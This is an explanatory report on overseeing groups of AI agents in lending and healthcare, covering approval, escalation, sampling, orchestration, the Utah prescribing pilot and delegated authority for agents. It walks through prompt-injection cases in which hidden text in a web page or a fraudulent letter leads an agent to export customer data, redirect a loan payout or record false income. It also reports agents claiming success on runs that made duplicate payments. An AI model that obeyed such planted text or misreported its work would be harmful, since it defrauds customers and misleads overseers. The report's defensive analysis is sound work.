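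Tencent's coding agent, one of IMDA's case studies, can read files freely but needs approval to change them, and the approval lasts for one session. An engineer can permanently approve a type of command for a project, but the software asks for approval again if a later command of that type looks suspicious. It also explains complex commands and their side effects in plain language. This design spares engineers constant interruptions, but permanent approval is safe only if the software recognises when a command of an approved type is dangerous.

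Irreversible actions are harder to identify in lending. A bank can reverse a refusal, but by then the applicant may have lost the flat the loan was for. The bank therefore has to judge whether a decision is reversible for the applicant as well as for itself.

*Escalation* sends a case to a person when something is abnormal, such as a low confidence score, conflicting documents or repeated failed attempts to use a tool. Guda and colleagues automated identity checks, and their system resolved about four in five cases automatically on the same day. If a lending group did equally well and people took the rest, they would receive about 100 of its 500 daily applications. IMDA adds that the system should refuse an action by default when the human supervisor is unreachable or no approval policy covers it. Without this default, an action would go ahead when nobody answers the escalation.

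Escalation fails when the agents are wrong and nothing looks abnormal. In Guda and colleagues' system, for example, the agents consistently followed an outdated policy. *Sampling* can find such errors because it does not depend on the system to recognise them. A reviewer can check 200 randomly chosen actions a day in just under seven hours. That is 2% of the total, so on average the reviewer will see 2% of the wrong actions, and the rest will stand unless somebody complains. Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that a group of agents has a problem, but it does little to protect any particular applicant.

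Organisations should also check the reviewers. IMDA recommends tracking override rates and response times, and looking for individuals whose decisions differ sharply from those of their colleagues. A low override rate may mean that reviewers are missing errors, or that the agents make few of them. A bank could find out which by adding a few cases with known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

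These methods can be combined. The lending bank might require approval for large loans, escalate applications with conflicting documents and review a sample of the rest. As of December 2026, the methods are available and official advice recommends several of them, but there is little public evidence of how many harmful errors they catch in regulated work.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah may provide some. Until 5 October 2027, an app from the company Nolla Health can issue first prescriptions for acne to adults without a doctor's visit. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes narrow limits: the app takes no severe cases and can choose only from preapproved treatments for the skin, based on photographs of the face and structured clinical data. Human review recedes in three stages:

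- For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it.
- In a second stage covering 500 patients, the app prescribes alone and a physician reviews its decisions daily.
- After that, a physician checks a sample each week.

Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) says the state is relaxing certain rules for the company but not endorsing its technology. It also bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm. Utah can relax only its own rules, so law professor Sara Gerke asks whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review.

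The first 100 patients can reveal common faults. If the app chose badly for one patient in ten, the physicians would have about ten chances to notice. Rare faults could go undetected, since the serious error rate could still be about 3% even if no errors occurred among those 100 patients.

Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations in real cases. Whether that is good depends on what the disagreements were about, because a disagreement over which cream to use is much less serious than one over a skin cancer. It also depends on how often two physicians would disagree about the same patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* expects companies in the state's sandbox, which relaxes rules for AI pilots, to publish the rate of disagreement between the AI and its reviewers alongside a measured rate between humans,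 with a general description of the disputed cases.

Automation bias could also explain part of a high agreement rate, if the physicians saw the app's choice before making their own. The American College of Physicians (ACP) argued that agreement between an AI tool and physicians does not on its own show that the tool is safe to use independently. It made this argument in a letter about an earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions.

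In the second stage, mistakes can reach patients. Daily review limits how long a mistake lasts. That is reasonable for a cream that the patient can stop using the next day, but much less so for a drug that can do lasting damage in one dose. The physician also sees mostly the same photographs and answers that the app used, so the review is unlikely to uncover something important that the patient left out.

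The weekly sample in the third stage mainly checks whether the app has become worse, for example after a software update. A small sample can miss errors. If 2% of prescriptions were wrong and the physician checked 20 a week, the sample would contain no errors in about two weeks out of three. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the advocacy group Public Citizen objects that such pilots make human review episodic rather than continuous. The objection is strongest at this stage, because physicians never see most of the prescriptions.

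The thresholds are numbers of patients, and treating 100 people does not show that the app treated them well. Utah's process partly corrects for this by expecting companies to report which performance benchmarks triggered each move to a new stage. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products* also asks applicants how they would return to an earlier stage if results got worse. Doctronic's thresholds are higher, at 250 patients with real-time review and another 1,000 with review afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Tanner (2026) reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that a practitioner was still authorising every Doctronic request in early November. Tanner also quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, who asked whether 95%, 80% or 70%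 accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis and said that nobody knows yet. Regulators need to choose a tolerable error rate before they can say how many patients a pilot needs.

In the EU, the later stages would probably fall under Article 22 of the GDPR if a prescription counts as a decision that significantly affects the patient. The decision is fully automated and uses health data, so the company would normally need the patient's explicit consent.

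Utah's own proposed law is stricter about what counts as review. Nonalgorithmic reports that a draft of 24 November defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, with authority to change or reject it. The draft excludes sampling, checks after the fact and arrangements in which the output goes ahead unless a clinician stops it. It also excludes review by clinicians who have too many outputs, or too little time or information, to judge each one. Only the first of Nolla's three stages could meet this definition. The draft would still allow the app to prescribe under the other two, but only through a temporary agreement with the state, with regular audits.

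## Orchestration: dividing work and limiting errors

When people review only a sample of cases, the system has to prevent or catch most errors. This depends largely on *orchestration*, which means dividing a task, deciding which agent or program does each part and in what order, combining the results, and handling failures.

Orchestration means directing the agents' work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from communication, which is how messages travel. Orchestration is also separate from authorisation, which determines what each agent may do, for example through digital tokens that carry delegated authority. In a lending group, orchestration makes sure that the income agent finishes before the scoring model starts, communication carries the income figure between them, and authorisation stops the income agent from opening an account.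 Even if every message and permission were correct, poor orchestration could let the group score an applicant before checking their income.

### Fixed plans and plans made by a model

Developers can write the sequence of steps in code. Language models may do the work within a step, but ordinary software chooses the next one. Alternatively, an orchestrator agent can make a plan for each case and revise it along the way.

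With a fixed sequence, a bank can test every route through the process and show a supervisor that no account opens before the identity check. Developers can't foresee every case, though. If an applicant has two employers and is paid partly in a foreign currency, a fixed sequence may have to send the case to an employee. If a model makes the plan, it could add steps to obtain a second contract and an exchange rate. But the bank can only test a sample of the plans the model might produce, and it may have to explain why two similar applicants went through different checks. Recovery is also harder because, as Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, developers can't write code in advance to undo every sequence that a model might choose.

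Some evidence suggests that people still divide tasks better than automated tools do. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) describes an experiment by Jwalapuram and colleagues on a task with a lot of context. GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5 when an expert divided the task, while six frameworks that automatically build groups of agents failed it. Models have improved since GPT-5, so the gap may now be smaller.

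Reid and colleagues advise organisations to first consider whether a fixed workflow would be enough. For regulated work, a sensible compromise is to fix the main steps and let agents choose their methods within each one. The income agent could then decide which documents to read, but it couldn't skip the identity check.

### Handing over and resuming work

In a *structured handover*, an agent fills in a form with set fields instead of writing free text. Reid and colleagues describe a travel assistant that asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney. With a free-text request, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. With a form, the departure airport is blank, so the agent asks for it. In lending, a form could require a pay period next to every income figure. Software would reject a missing period, but it would accept "monthly"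 beside an annual salary unless it also checked whether the amount was plausible.

Long tasks also need *saved state*, a durable record of completed steps that lets work continue after a crash or a pause for approval. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends saving the output of each model call as a separate step, because calls are slow and expensive and their outputs can't be reproduced reliably. Without the saved output, a server restart could repeat the call and turn a refusal into an approval.

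Current software does not always resume correctly. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five widely used agent frameworks with scripted failures and no language models, so the faults came from the frameworks themselves. LangGraph repeated recorded work after a crash. CrewAI repeated completed steps when it restored a saved run, contrary to its documentation. When several processes simultaneously resumed a task that was waiting for approval, each usually carried out the approved action, so a loan that an employee approved once could be paid out twice. Khan fixed this with a shared record that marks the approval as used before any process can act on it. The tests covered releases from mid-2026, and later versions may behave differently.

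### Repeating and undoing actions

When a payment request times out, the agent can't tell whether the payment failed or only the confirmation got lost. Retrying is safe if the action is *idempotent*, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. A service can make payments idempotent by accepting a key, a unique label that the agent attaches to the request and reuses for every retry. The service then carries out only one payment per key.

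In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine recent models in 25,930 runs with simulated services such as billing and email. When the confirmation was lost but the agent could check whether the action had happened, the strongest models created duplicates in 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still on its way, they found no sign of it, tried again and created duplicates in 56% of runs. Better reasoning can't solve this, because a delayed request looks the same as a failed one until it arrives. Offering keys on every service cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

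The agents reported success in 90% of the runs with duplicates, so a bank can't rely on their reports to find double payments. The bank should require keys from any payment system it connects to agents. Li caused the faults deliberately, so these rates don't measure how often duplicates occur in normal operation.

If a later step fails, the group may have to undo earlier ones with *compensating actions*, such as cancelling a flight after the hotel booking falls through. *POLAR* (2026) traces this method, called a saga, to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem. Perera and colleagues' version uses software outside the model to log every tool call. If a call fails, the software retries it, then looks for an alternative, and finally undoes the completed actions in reverse order. In their tests, this was at least 1.5 times better in both speed and model usage than having a language model plan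 the recovery.

Their software treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find an action that reverses it. This is dangerous in a bank, which can't unsend a refusal letter. The bank should treat any tool without a compensating action as irreversible and place it as late in the process as possible. Undoing work is also harder when agents run at the same time. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) warns that reversing one agent's work may require coordination with the others. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

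Orchestration also needs limits on time, spending and retries. Like approval rules, these belong in code rather than in a prompt, and they should cover the whole group. If an orchestrator tries an agent three times and that agent tries a tool three times on each attempt, the tool receives nine requests. In Li's tests, automatic retries that the agent could not see reduced the share of tasks completed exactly once from 72% to 50%. A case that reaches a limit should stop, keep its saved state and go to a person.

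### A fixed check before outside effects

Before an agent does something that affects the outside world, such as paying out a loan, ordinary software can check the request against written rules. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, built and tested a check of this kind. The agent submits a structured request that includes the action, its purpose and the supporting evidence. The software then returns one of three results:

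- **Deny**, if any rule prohibits the action.
- **Review**, if no rule prohibits it but a rule requires a person, necessary evidence is missing or no rule covers the action.
- **Allow**, in all other cases.

A prohibition always overrides other rules, whatever order they are in. The evidence must also be of the right type, so ten weak documents can't replace one required approval. A small statistical model scores each document on features such as its source, age and signature, but fixed rules determine the final decision.

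On 60,000 synthetic cases, the software gave the expected answer 98.9% of the time and never allowed an action that it should have stopped. The expected answers followed the same logic as the software, so this result mainly shows that it works as designed. The more useful test removed one safeguard at a time. The software wrongly allowed 28.7% of all cases without the evidence requirement, 21.2% without priority for prohibitions, and 12.8% without automatic review of unknown actions.

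Two people also judged 150 invented scenarios based on EU and Austrian rules and agreed on every one: 80 to allow, 20 to review and 50 to deny. VeriWeave allowed none of the 70 it should have stopped, though with so few cases the true error rate could be about 4%. It also sent 30 of the 80 acceptable actions to a person. At that rate, a bank with 400 acceptable payouts a day would review 150 of them unnecessarily. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that such a load could lead staff to approve mechanically or bypass the check, and they recommend more specific rules.

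A language model, Gemma 4 31B, did better on the same scenarios, matching the human answer in 146 of them and also allowing nothing it should have stopped. This weakens the accuracy argument for fixed rules. But the researchers did not test Gemma on their deliberately misleading cases, and with fixed rules anyone can rerun an old decision and get the same result.

The check would enforce an outdated rule as consistently as a current one. It can confirm that a payslip is recent and signed, but not that the income agent read it correctly. The software is a research prototype with no published results from production use.

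### How errors add up

Small errors accumulate over a long task. If each of a task's 20 steps is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. At that rate, about 91 of 500 loan applications a day would contain at least one error.

Suppose a checker examines each step, catches 90% of errors and sends any application with a detected error to a person. Each step now has a 0.9% chance of a detected error and a 0.1% chance of a missed one. The chance that an application gets through all 20 steps without an alert is 0.991²⁰, or about 83.5%, so the other 16.5%, or 83 applications a day, go to people. Only eight a day finish with an undetected error, and the share of automatically completed applications that are correct rises from 82% to 98%.

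A single check at the end with the same catch rate would give similar totals, with 82 cases sent to people and nine errors missed. But by then the agents may have paid out the loan, which is a good reason to check before any step with outside effects.

This calculation assumes that the checker never raises a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, false alarms accumulate over 20 steps as well. People then receive 159 cases a day, nearly half of which contain no error.

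The calculation also assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of the agents' mistakes. If both use the same model, the checker may misread the same payslip in the same way. Anchan and Sen represent this by multiplying the checker's catch rate by one minus its dependence on the agent. With a dependence of 0.5, a catch rate of 90% falls to 45%. They treat this formula as an assumption and have not tested it, but it shows how much is at stake:

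| Checker, for 500 applications of 20 steps | Sent to people | Finish with an error | Finish correctly without a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 91 | 409 |
| Catches 90% of errors, no false alarms | 83 | 8 | 409 |
| Catches 90% of errors, wrongly flags 1% of correct steps | 159 | 7 | 334 |
| Shares the agents' weaknesses and catches only 45% | 43 | 48 | 409 |

In the last row, people receive about half as many cases as with the independent checker, but six times as many errors get through. A manager who saw only the number of escalations might think the agents had improved.

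Errors in different steps of a case may also be related. If they cluster in a few difficult applications, fewer than 91 applications go wrong, and in the extreme case only five would. But a model may become less reliable as its context grows. Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent whose error rate rises from 1% at the start to 5% by the 22nd step. A bank should therefore measure how often whole cases succeed, because multiplying the success rates of separate steps could give an estimate that is too high or too low.

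### When models make the same mistakes

Using different models to do the work and to check it may help less than a bank expects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models on one set of benchmarks. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. This rate was only about two percentage points higher when the models shared a developer. More accurate models also agreed on their mistakes more often.

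Voting is also less reliable when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but it was often outvoted.

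Discussion between agents can make this worse. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view. Reid and colleagues suggest collecting each agent's first answer before it sees the others. This removes the pressure to conform but does not correct a mistake that all the models already share. Comparing an income figure with bank deposits or payroll records is a better check, because those records do not depend on how any model read the payslip.

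### Why groups of agents fail and when they help

Early research on groups of agents found many failures and little benefit. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, with more than 1,600 annotated records of runs from seven frameworks. They developed their failure categories from a close reading of 150 records. The failures came from poor system design, misunderstandings between agents and inadequate checking of the results. About a third were misunderstandings, according to Reid and colleagues. The study by Cemri and colleagues is most useful as a catalogue of faults, since the systems it examined are now old.

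In a more controlled comparison, Kim and colleagues tested single agents and four kinds of group in 260 configurations, with the same tools and a similar computing budget. The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, where agents could research different topics in parallel, groups with an orchestrator scored 0.631 on average, compared with 0.349 for a single agent, an increase of 81%. In a Minecraft planning task, where each step depended on the last, every kind of group did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Agents in the groups spent effort looking up recipes and checking inventories that a single agent could already see. Across all tasks and kinds of group, the average change was close to zero.

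Adding agents tended to stop improving results once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. An agent reliable enough for a bank to let it approve loans unsupervised would already be above that threshold, so this pattern suggests that adding agents is unlikely to make a bank's system more accurate. The threshold is only a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained about 37% of the variation in results on new data, and the newest AI models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now well behind the best current models.

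In the study, groups whose agents worked separately "amplified" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for groups with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not how often tasks failed. The groups failed at tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

Later studies suggest that some apparent benefits of groups came from extra computation. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) allowed single agents and groups the same amount of reasoning text. On questions that required several linked facts, single agents did as well as groups or better. They explain that a summary passed between agents can't contain more information about the task than the original material, so a single agent with all the material has an advantage if it can use a long context well.

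*PACE* (2026) combined results from many studies and found that groups of agents scored an average of 3.2 percentage points lower than a single model answering once, over 358 comparisons. Groups scored 5.1 points lower than single models that could answer several times. About half of the 358 comparisons came from one study, and giving every study equal weight reduced the 3.2-point gap to 1.0 point.

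Anchan and Sen found a case where dividing the work did help. Their agents had to reconcile a ledger, with one transaction per step. They measured how quickly a single agent became less accurate as its context grew, and how much each handover reduced accuracy. From these measurements they predicted that handing over to a fresh agent every five steps would be better on tasks longer than about ten steps. The divided system did better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They did not test shorter tasks, and they used only one model and one kind of task.

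A bank could make the same two measurements on its own loan files before deciding how many agents to use. It may still prefer several agents for their narrower permissions, even if one would be slightly more accurate. In that case, it should weigh the lost accuracy against the added security and test whether its checks make up for the loss.

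## Agent identity and delegated authority

Narrow permissions protect a bank only if its other systems can identify each agent and block any request beyond that agent's permissions. If five lending agents share one password, the customer database can't distinguish them, and the agent that reads documents from strangers has the same access as the one that pays out loans.

### Authentication, authorisation, delegation and attribution

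When an income agent asks the bank's document store for a payslip, *authentication* establishes which agent is asking, and *authorisation* determines whether it may read that payslip. *Delegation* is when one party gives another authority to act on its behalf, so a record of it shows whom the agent is working for, such as the lending manager. *Attribution* is when an auditor later works out who did what and on whose authority.

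A system can check permissions correctly and still record the wrong actor. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) describes an agent that reaches a customer database with an employee's own *token*, a digital pass that software presents instead of a password. Text on a web page then causes the agent to export the customer list at 2 a.m. The database accepts the token, confirms that the employee may export the list and logs the employee's name. The permission check works as designed, but the agent has impersonated the employee, so an auditor would wrongly attribute the export to the employee.

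*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that draws on public comments, reports that people commonly share their own credentials with agents, or run an agent under their own account on a laptop, which gives it all of their access. NIST is particularly concerned about payments and health data, because organisations in those fields must be able to prove who carried out a transaction.

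Giving each agent its own identity raises the question of what counts as one agent. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a discussion of this at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Existing practice often fails to distinguish the identity of a program from the identity of one running copy of it. A bank may need to identify both. If a faulty update reached three of the income agent's 20 copies, the bank would need records of which copy handled each case to find the affected applicants.

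### The confused deputy

A *confused deputy* is a program that someone leads into using its legitimate authority for an unintended purpose. The term comes from a 1988 article by Norm Hardy.

Suppose a payout agent is allowed to pay out approved loans and update the account that receives the money. A fraudster sends the bank a letter that appears to come from an applicant's employer and contains hidden text telling any automated reader to change the account number. If the agent follows this instruction, the request passes authentication because it comes from the payout agent, and it passes authorisation because the agent is allowed to update accounts. The log is also accurate, and the fraudster has not had to steal a password or break into any system.

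Narrower authority would have helped here, though better authentication would not have. If the agent could have paid only into an account the bank had already verified by other means, the hidden text would have had no effect. This is the reasoning behind *least privilege*, the rule that an agent holds only the permissions its current task requires.

### One chain of authority, step by step

Suppose a lending manager puts an orchestrator in charge of the day's applications for loans of up to €5,000. For application 312, the orchestrator gives the income check to an income agent, which asks a third agent, the document reader, to transcribe one payslip. A well-designed chain could work like this:

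1. The bank's platform gives each agent an identity when it starts. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for this, already in wide use for ordinary server software. The platform checks facts about the running program, such as where it is running, and issues a short-lived credential tied to a private key, a secret that only that agent's software holds.
2. The manager logs in and authorises the orchestrator through OAuth, a standard that lets people give software limited access without sharing a password. The bank's authorisation server issues a token that identifies both the manager and the orchestrator. The token lasts an hour, after which the orchestrator needs a new one.
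3. The orchestrator's software requests a narrower token for the income agent. It uses OAuth *token exchange*, a standard from 2020 that replaces one token with another and can record both the person who delegated and the agent acting for them. The new token lasts five minutes. It allows the income agent to read the documents for application 312 and record one income figure.
4. The server binds the new token to the income agent's own identity. An ordinary *bearer token* works for whoever holds it, much like cash. A *sender-constrained token* works only if the sender also proves that it holds a particular private key. Two standards provide this proof: mutual TLS, when two programs connect, and DPoP, with each request.
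5. The income agent asks for the documents. An *enforcement point*, a component outside the model that can refuse an action, checks that the token is genuine, current and not revoked, that it belongs to the agent presenting it, and that it covers these documents. It logs the decision together with the chain of delegation.
6. The income agent's software makes the same kind of exchange for the document reader, whose token covers one payslip for 30 seconds.

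The language model should never receive a token or a key. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo et al., 2026), an IETF draft by engineers from AWS, OpenAI, Okta and other companies, makes this an absolute requirement. The harness adds the credential to each tool call, so hidden text in a document can't make the model disclose it. The draft also rejects static API keys, which many developers use because they are quick to set up. These keys don't identify the agent that presents them, and they are typically long-lived and hard to replace.

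In this chain, authority shrinks with each transfer and can never grow, a property called *attenuation*. OAuth token exchange does not guarantee this, so the bank has to configure its server to refuse requests for broader authority. *Capability tokens*, such as macaroons and Biscuit, have attenuation built in, because any holder can add a restriction, such as "application 312 only", but cannot remove one.

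The next table shows how much an attacker could achieve at each point, and what happens when the bank revokes a token.

| Agent and its authority | A thief copies the token | An attacker hijacks the agent | The bank revokes the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator: the day's applications, loans up to €5,000 | Useless without the orchestrator's key | Can approve and pay out any of the day's loans within the limit | All three agents stop |
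| Income agent: documents and one income figure for application 312 | Useless without the income agent's key | Can read one applicant's documents and record a false income | The income agent and document reader stop |
| Document reader: one payslip | Useless without the document reader's key | Can read one payslip and return a false transcript | Only the document reader stops |

If all three agents shared the orchestrator's bearer token instead, a thief who copied it from any of them could pay out loans, and so could a hijacked document reader. To stop the document reader, the bank would have to revoke the shared token, which would halt every application in progress.

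Attenuation does not limit the orchestrator, which needs broad authority to pass parts of it on. The bank could reduce this risk by having the manager authorise the payout agent separately, so that the orchestrator never holds the power to pay. A hijacked orchestrator could still request a payment from the payout agent, so the bank would also need a fixed check that the loan has been approved before any money leaves.

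Revocation can also take effect late. If the document store verifies tokens itself without checking with the issuing server, it may accept a revoked token until it expires. An agent that makes two requests a second could make 600 more if its token has five minutes left. Kasselman and colleagues recommend short lifetimes partly for this reason. They also recommend that systems subscribe to security alerts and stop relying on earlier permission decisions as soon as one arrives. Revocation cannot reverse a payment the agent has already made or recall a document it has already passed on.

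### Testing the chain against four threats

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built and tested a small version of such a chain. They assume that an attacker fully controls the output of an agent's model, and ask whether the agent can still exceed the authority that someone explicitly gave it. They consider four threats:

- a confused deputy;
- theft of a token and its reuse elsewhere;
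- hidden instructions that lead an agent to use permissions beyond its task;
- a compromised sub-agent with more authority than its task needs.

The researchers derive eight requirements from these. The table lists each requirement, the standards they think can meet it directly, and their assessment of the authorisation rules in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools.

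| Requirement | Standards that can meet it directly | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent's authority traces back to a person's grant | Token exchange, capability tokens | In part |
| Delegation can only narrow authority | Capability tokens | No |
| A token works only for the agent that received it | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP | In part |
| Credentials expire quickly | OAuth, token exchange, SPIFFE | Yes |
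| Keys and secrets change automatically | SPIFFE | Unclear |
| Revocation promptly reaches every enforcement point | None | Unclear |
| A tamper-evident log links each privileged action to its chain | None | Unclear |
| Infrastructure outside the model decides what to allow | OAuth, capability tokens | In part |

"Unclear" marks requirements on which the paper's tables conflict, where one lists MCP as partial and another lists it as lacking the feature. Dantuluri and Sundi consider the last requirement the most important, because an attacker who controls the model also controls any permission check the model makes. Several standards allow enforcement outside the model, but none requires it.

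They found that three popular agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, met none of the eight requirements by default. They ran only LangGraph, with a script in place of the language model. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the specification for MCP. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, so the result means developers have to add these protections themselves. An independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic similarly found that LangGraph and two other toolkits did not by default recheck the specific values in an agent's request before carrying it out.

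The researchers then wrote a *broker*, about 160 lines of code that issues the tokens and checks every tool call. They compared it with a system they had also designed, in which all the agents share one powerful token and the model decides what is allowed. All four attacks succeeded against the shared token and failed against the broker. The broker also withstood 11 attacks aimed at its design, such as removing a restriction or using an expired token, and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens.

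In another test, the researchers simulated 2,000 cases in which an attacker had taken over a sub-agent in a synthetic environment with 8,100 possible actions. With the shared token, the sub-agent could always perform all 8,100. With the broker, it could perform an average of 1.5, exactly the actions in its assigned task. The size of this reduction depends on how large the researchers made the environment. They considered it more important that the number of actions the sub-agent could perform no longer grew with the environment, so connecting a new database would not make a hijacked income agent more dangerous.

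Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, so decisions for a lending group with 10,000 actions a day would take about 26 milliseconds in total. A broker on a separate server would take longer because of network delays, but still far less time than the language model. Keeping the broker and the identity system running reliably is a larger burden, because a bank whose broker fails has to stop its agents or let them work unchecked.

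These results show that the mechanism works if its assumptions hold. One assumption is that attackers can't present another agent's identity. When the researchers let an attacker do so, the stolen token worked. The tests also took each sub-agent's task as given and used no live model. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker for others to test. They report no production results for its authorisation controls.

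Dantuluri and Sundi cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. More than 40% exposed tools without authentication. The researchers also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. A bank that connects its agents to outside tools can't assume that the servers providing them check tokens properly.

### Actions that are permitted but unintended

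The broker prevents confused deputy attacks only when the action falls outside the agent's grant. It can't detect an action that is within the grant but doesn't serve the manager's purpose. The income agent must be able to record any plausible income, because nobody knows the right figure in advance. If hidden text leads it to record €6,000 instead of €2,000, its identity, token and delegation are all still valid, so the broker allows the entry.

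More detailed permissions can reduce this problem. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth that lets software request permission for a specific action instead of a general category. *Transaction tokens*, which the IETF is still developing, apply to one transaction and its details. An attacker can't use a payout token for €4,000 to pay €5,000. But if the income figure was false, the token will still authorise that payment to someone who should not have received the loan, so the bank needs to compare the income with outside records such as bank deposits.

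Someone also has to decide which permissions each task needs. This is manageable if people have fixed the main steps, because they can write the permissions for each step in advance. It is much harder when a model plans the work. Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn an agent's goal into a list of permissions, but their draft leaves out the method. If the orchestrator's model writes the list and the server grants everything on it, a hijacked orchestrator can pass all its own permissions to a sub-agent. The server therefore needs its own limits for each type of agent, such as a rule that the income agent can never receive permission to make payments.

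For the riskiest actions, the authorisation server can require a person's approval. The agent should not collect this approval itself, since a hijacked agent could fake it. Kasselman and colleagues propose that the server contact the person directly, for example through a phone notification, and grant access only after the person approves. They acknowledge that the existing protocol for this is poorly suited to approvals needed halfway through a task. As NIST warns, frequent requests lead to careless approvals, so this method can't make up for broad permissions.

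### Whose authority an unsupervised agent uses

Dantuluri and Sundi want every action to trace back to a person's grant of authority, but in unsupervised work there may be no obvious person. For example, if a loan application arrives at midnight and the agents start on it automatically, no employee has asked them to handle that case.

The bank could rely on a standing grant from the lending manager, as in the example above. This links every token to an identifiable person, but the manager may know nothing about application 312. An auditor who finds the manager's name in the log should not conclude that the manager decided the case. The log should show whether a person authorised the process or approved the specific decision, because the distinction matters under Article 22 of the GDPR.

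Alternatively, OAuth lets an agent obtain a token in its own name. The record then shows more accurately who acted, but no longer shows who is responsible. The bank would need a separate register that assigns each agent to an accountable manager, and would have to keep old versions of the register for as long as it keeps the logs.

Some agents switch between acting for a user and acting in their own name. An agent might answer an applicant's questions during the day, using the applicant's right to see their own file, and check the whole loan portfolio at night in its own name. If it still held the night-time token while talking to an applicant, a cleverly worded question could draw out another customer's data. The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation warns of security flaws in AI agent identity* reports that a 2025 white paper from the foundation, a digital identity standards body, found that current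 models can't track agents that switch this way. A bank can avoid the problem by using two agents with separate identities.

Tracing authority to a person also creates a privacy risk. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are hiding from their employer. If the request includes these details, the airline and other services learn far more than they need. Shared identifiers could also let companies link the same person's activities across services. In lending, a credit bureau has to know that the bank is allowed to request a report, but it does not need the names of the manager or the other agents in the chain. Kasselman and colleagues suggest using tokens that contain no readable details and that a service checks with the issuing server. The bank can then keep the full chain in its own records and disclose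 only what each outside service needs.

### The state of standards

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) started work on the subject in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The NCCoE asks for advice in the paper and sets no requirements. Its questions include whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do. It proposes to build on existing standards, including OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP. The project would initially cover agents inside an organisation and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. It would therefore cover a group of lending agents inside one bank, but not an applicant's own assistant that contacts the bank.

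The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the abstract of a talk by one of the paper's authors. NIST has since published two blog posts on the subject, most recently *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarises the comments and invites further feedback on a rolling basis. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's new term for AI. The next step is a draft project description. The eventual goal is a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products, but the centre had not published one as of December 2026.

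The IETF has worked out more of the technical details. Its WIMSE working group, which deals with the identity of running software, has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with its own version. The group will develop the text, but adoption does not mean that the IETF has approved it. The draft mostly explains how to combine existing standards. Some, such as token exchange and mutual TLS, have been finished for years, but others, including transaction tokens and the method for carrying authority between organisations' servers, are still drafts.

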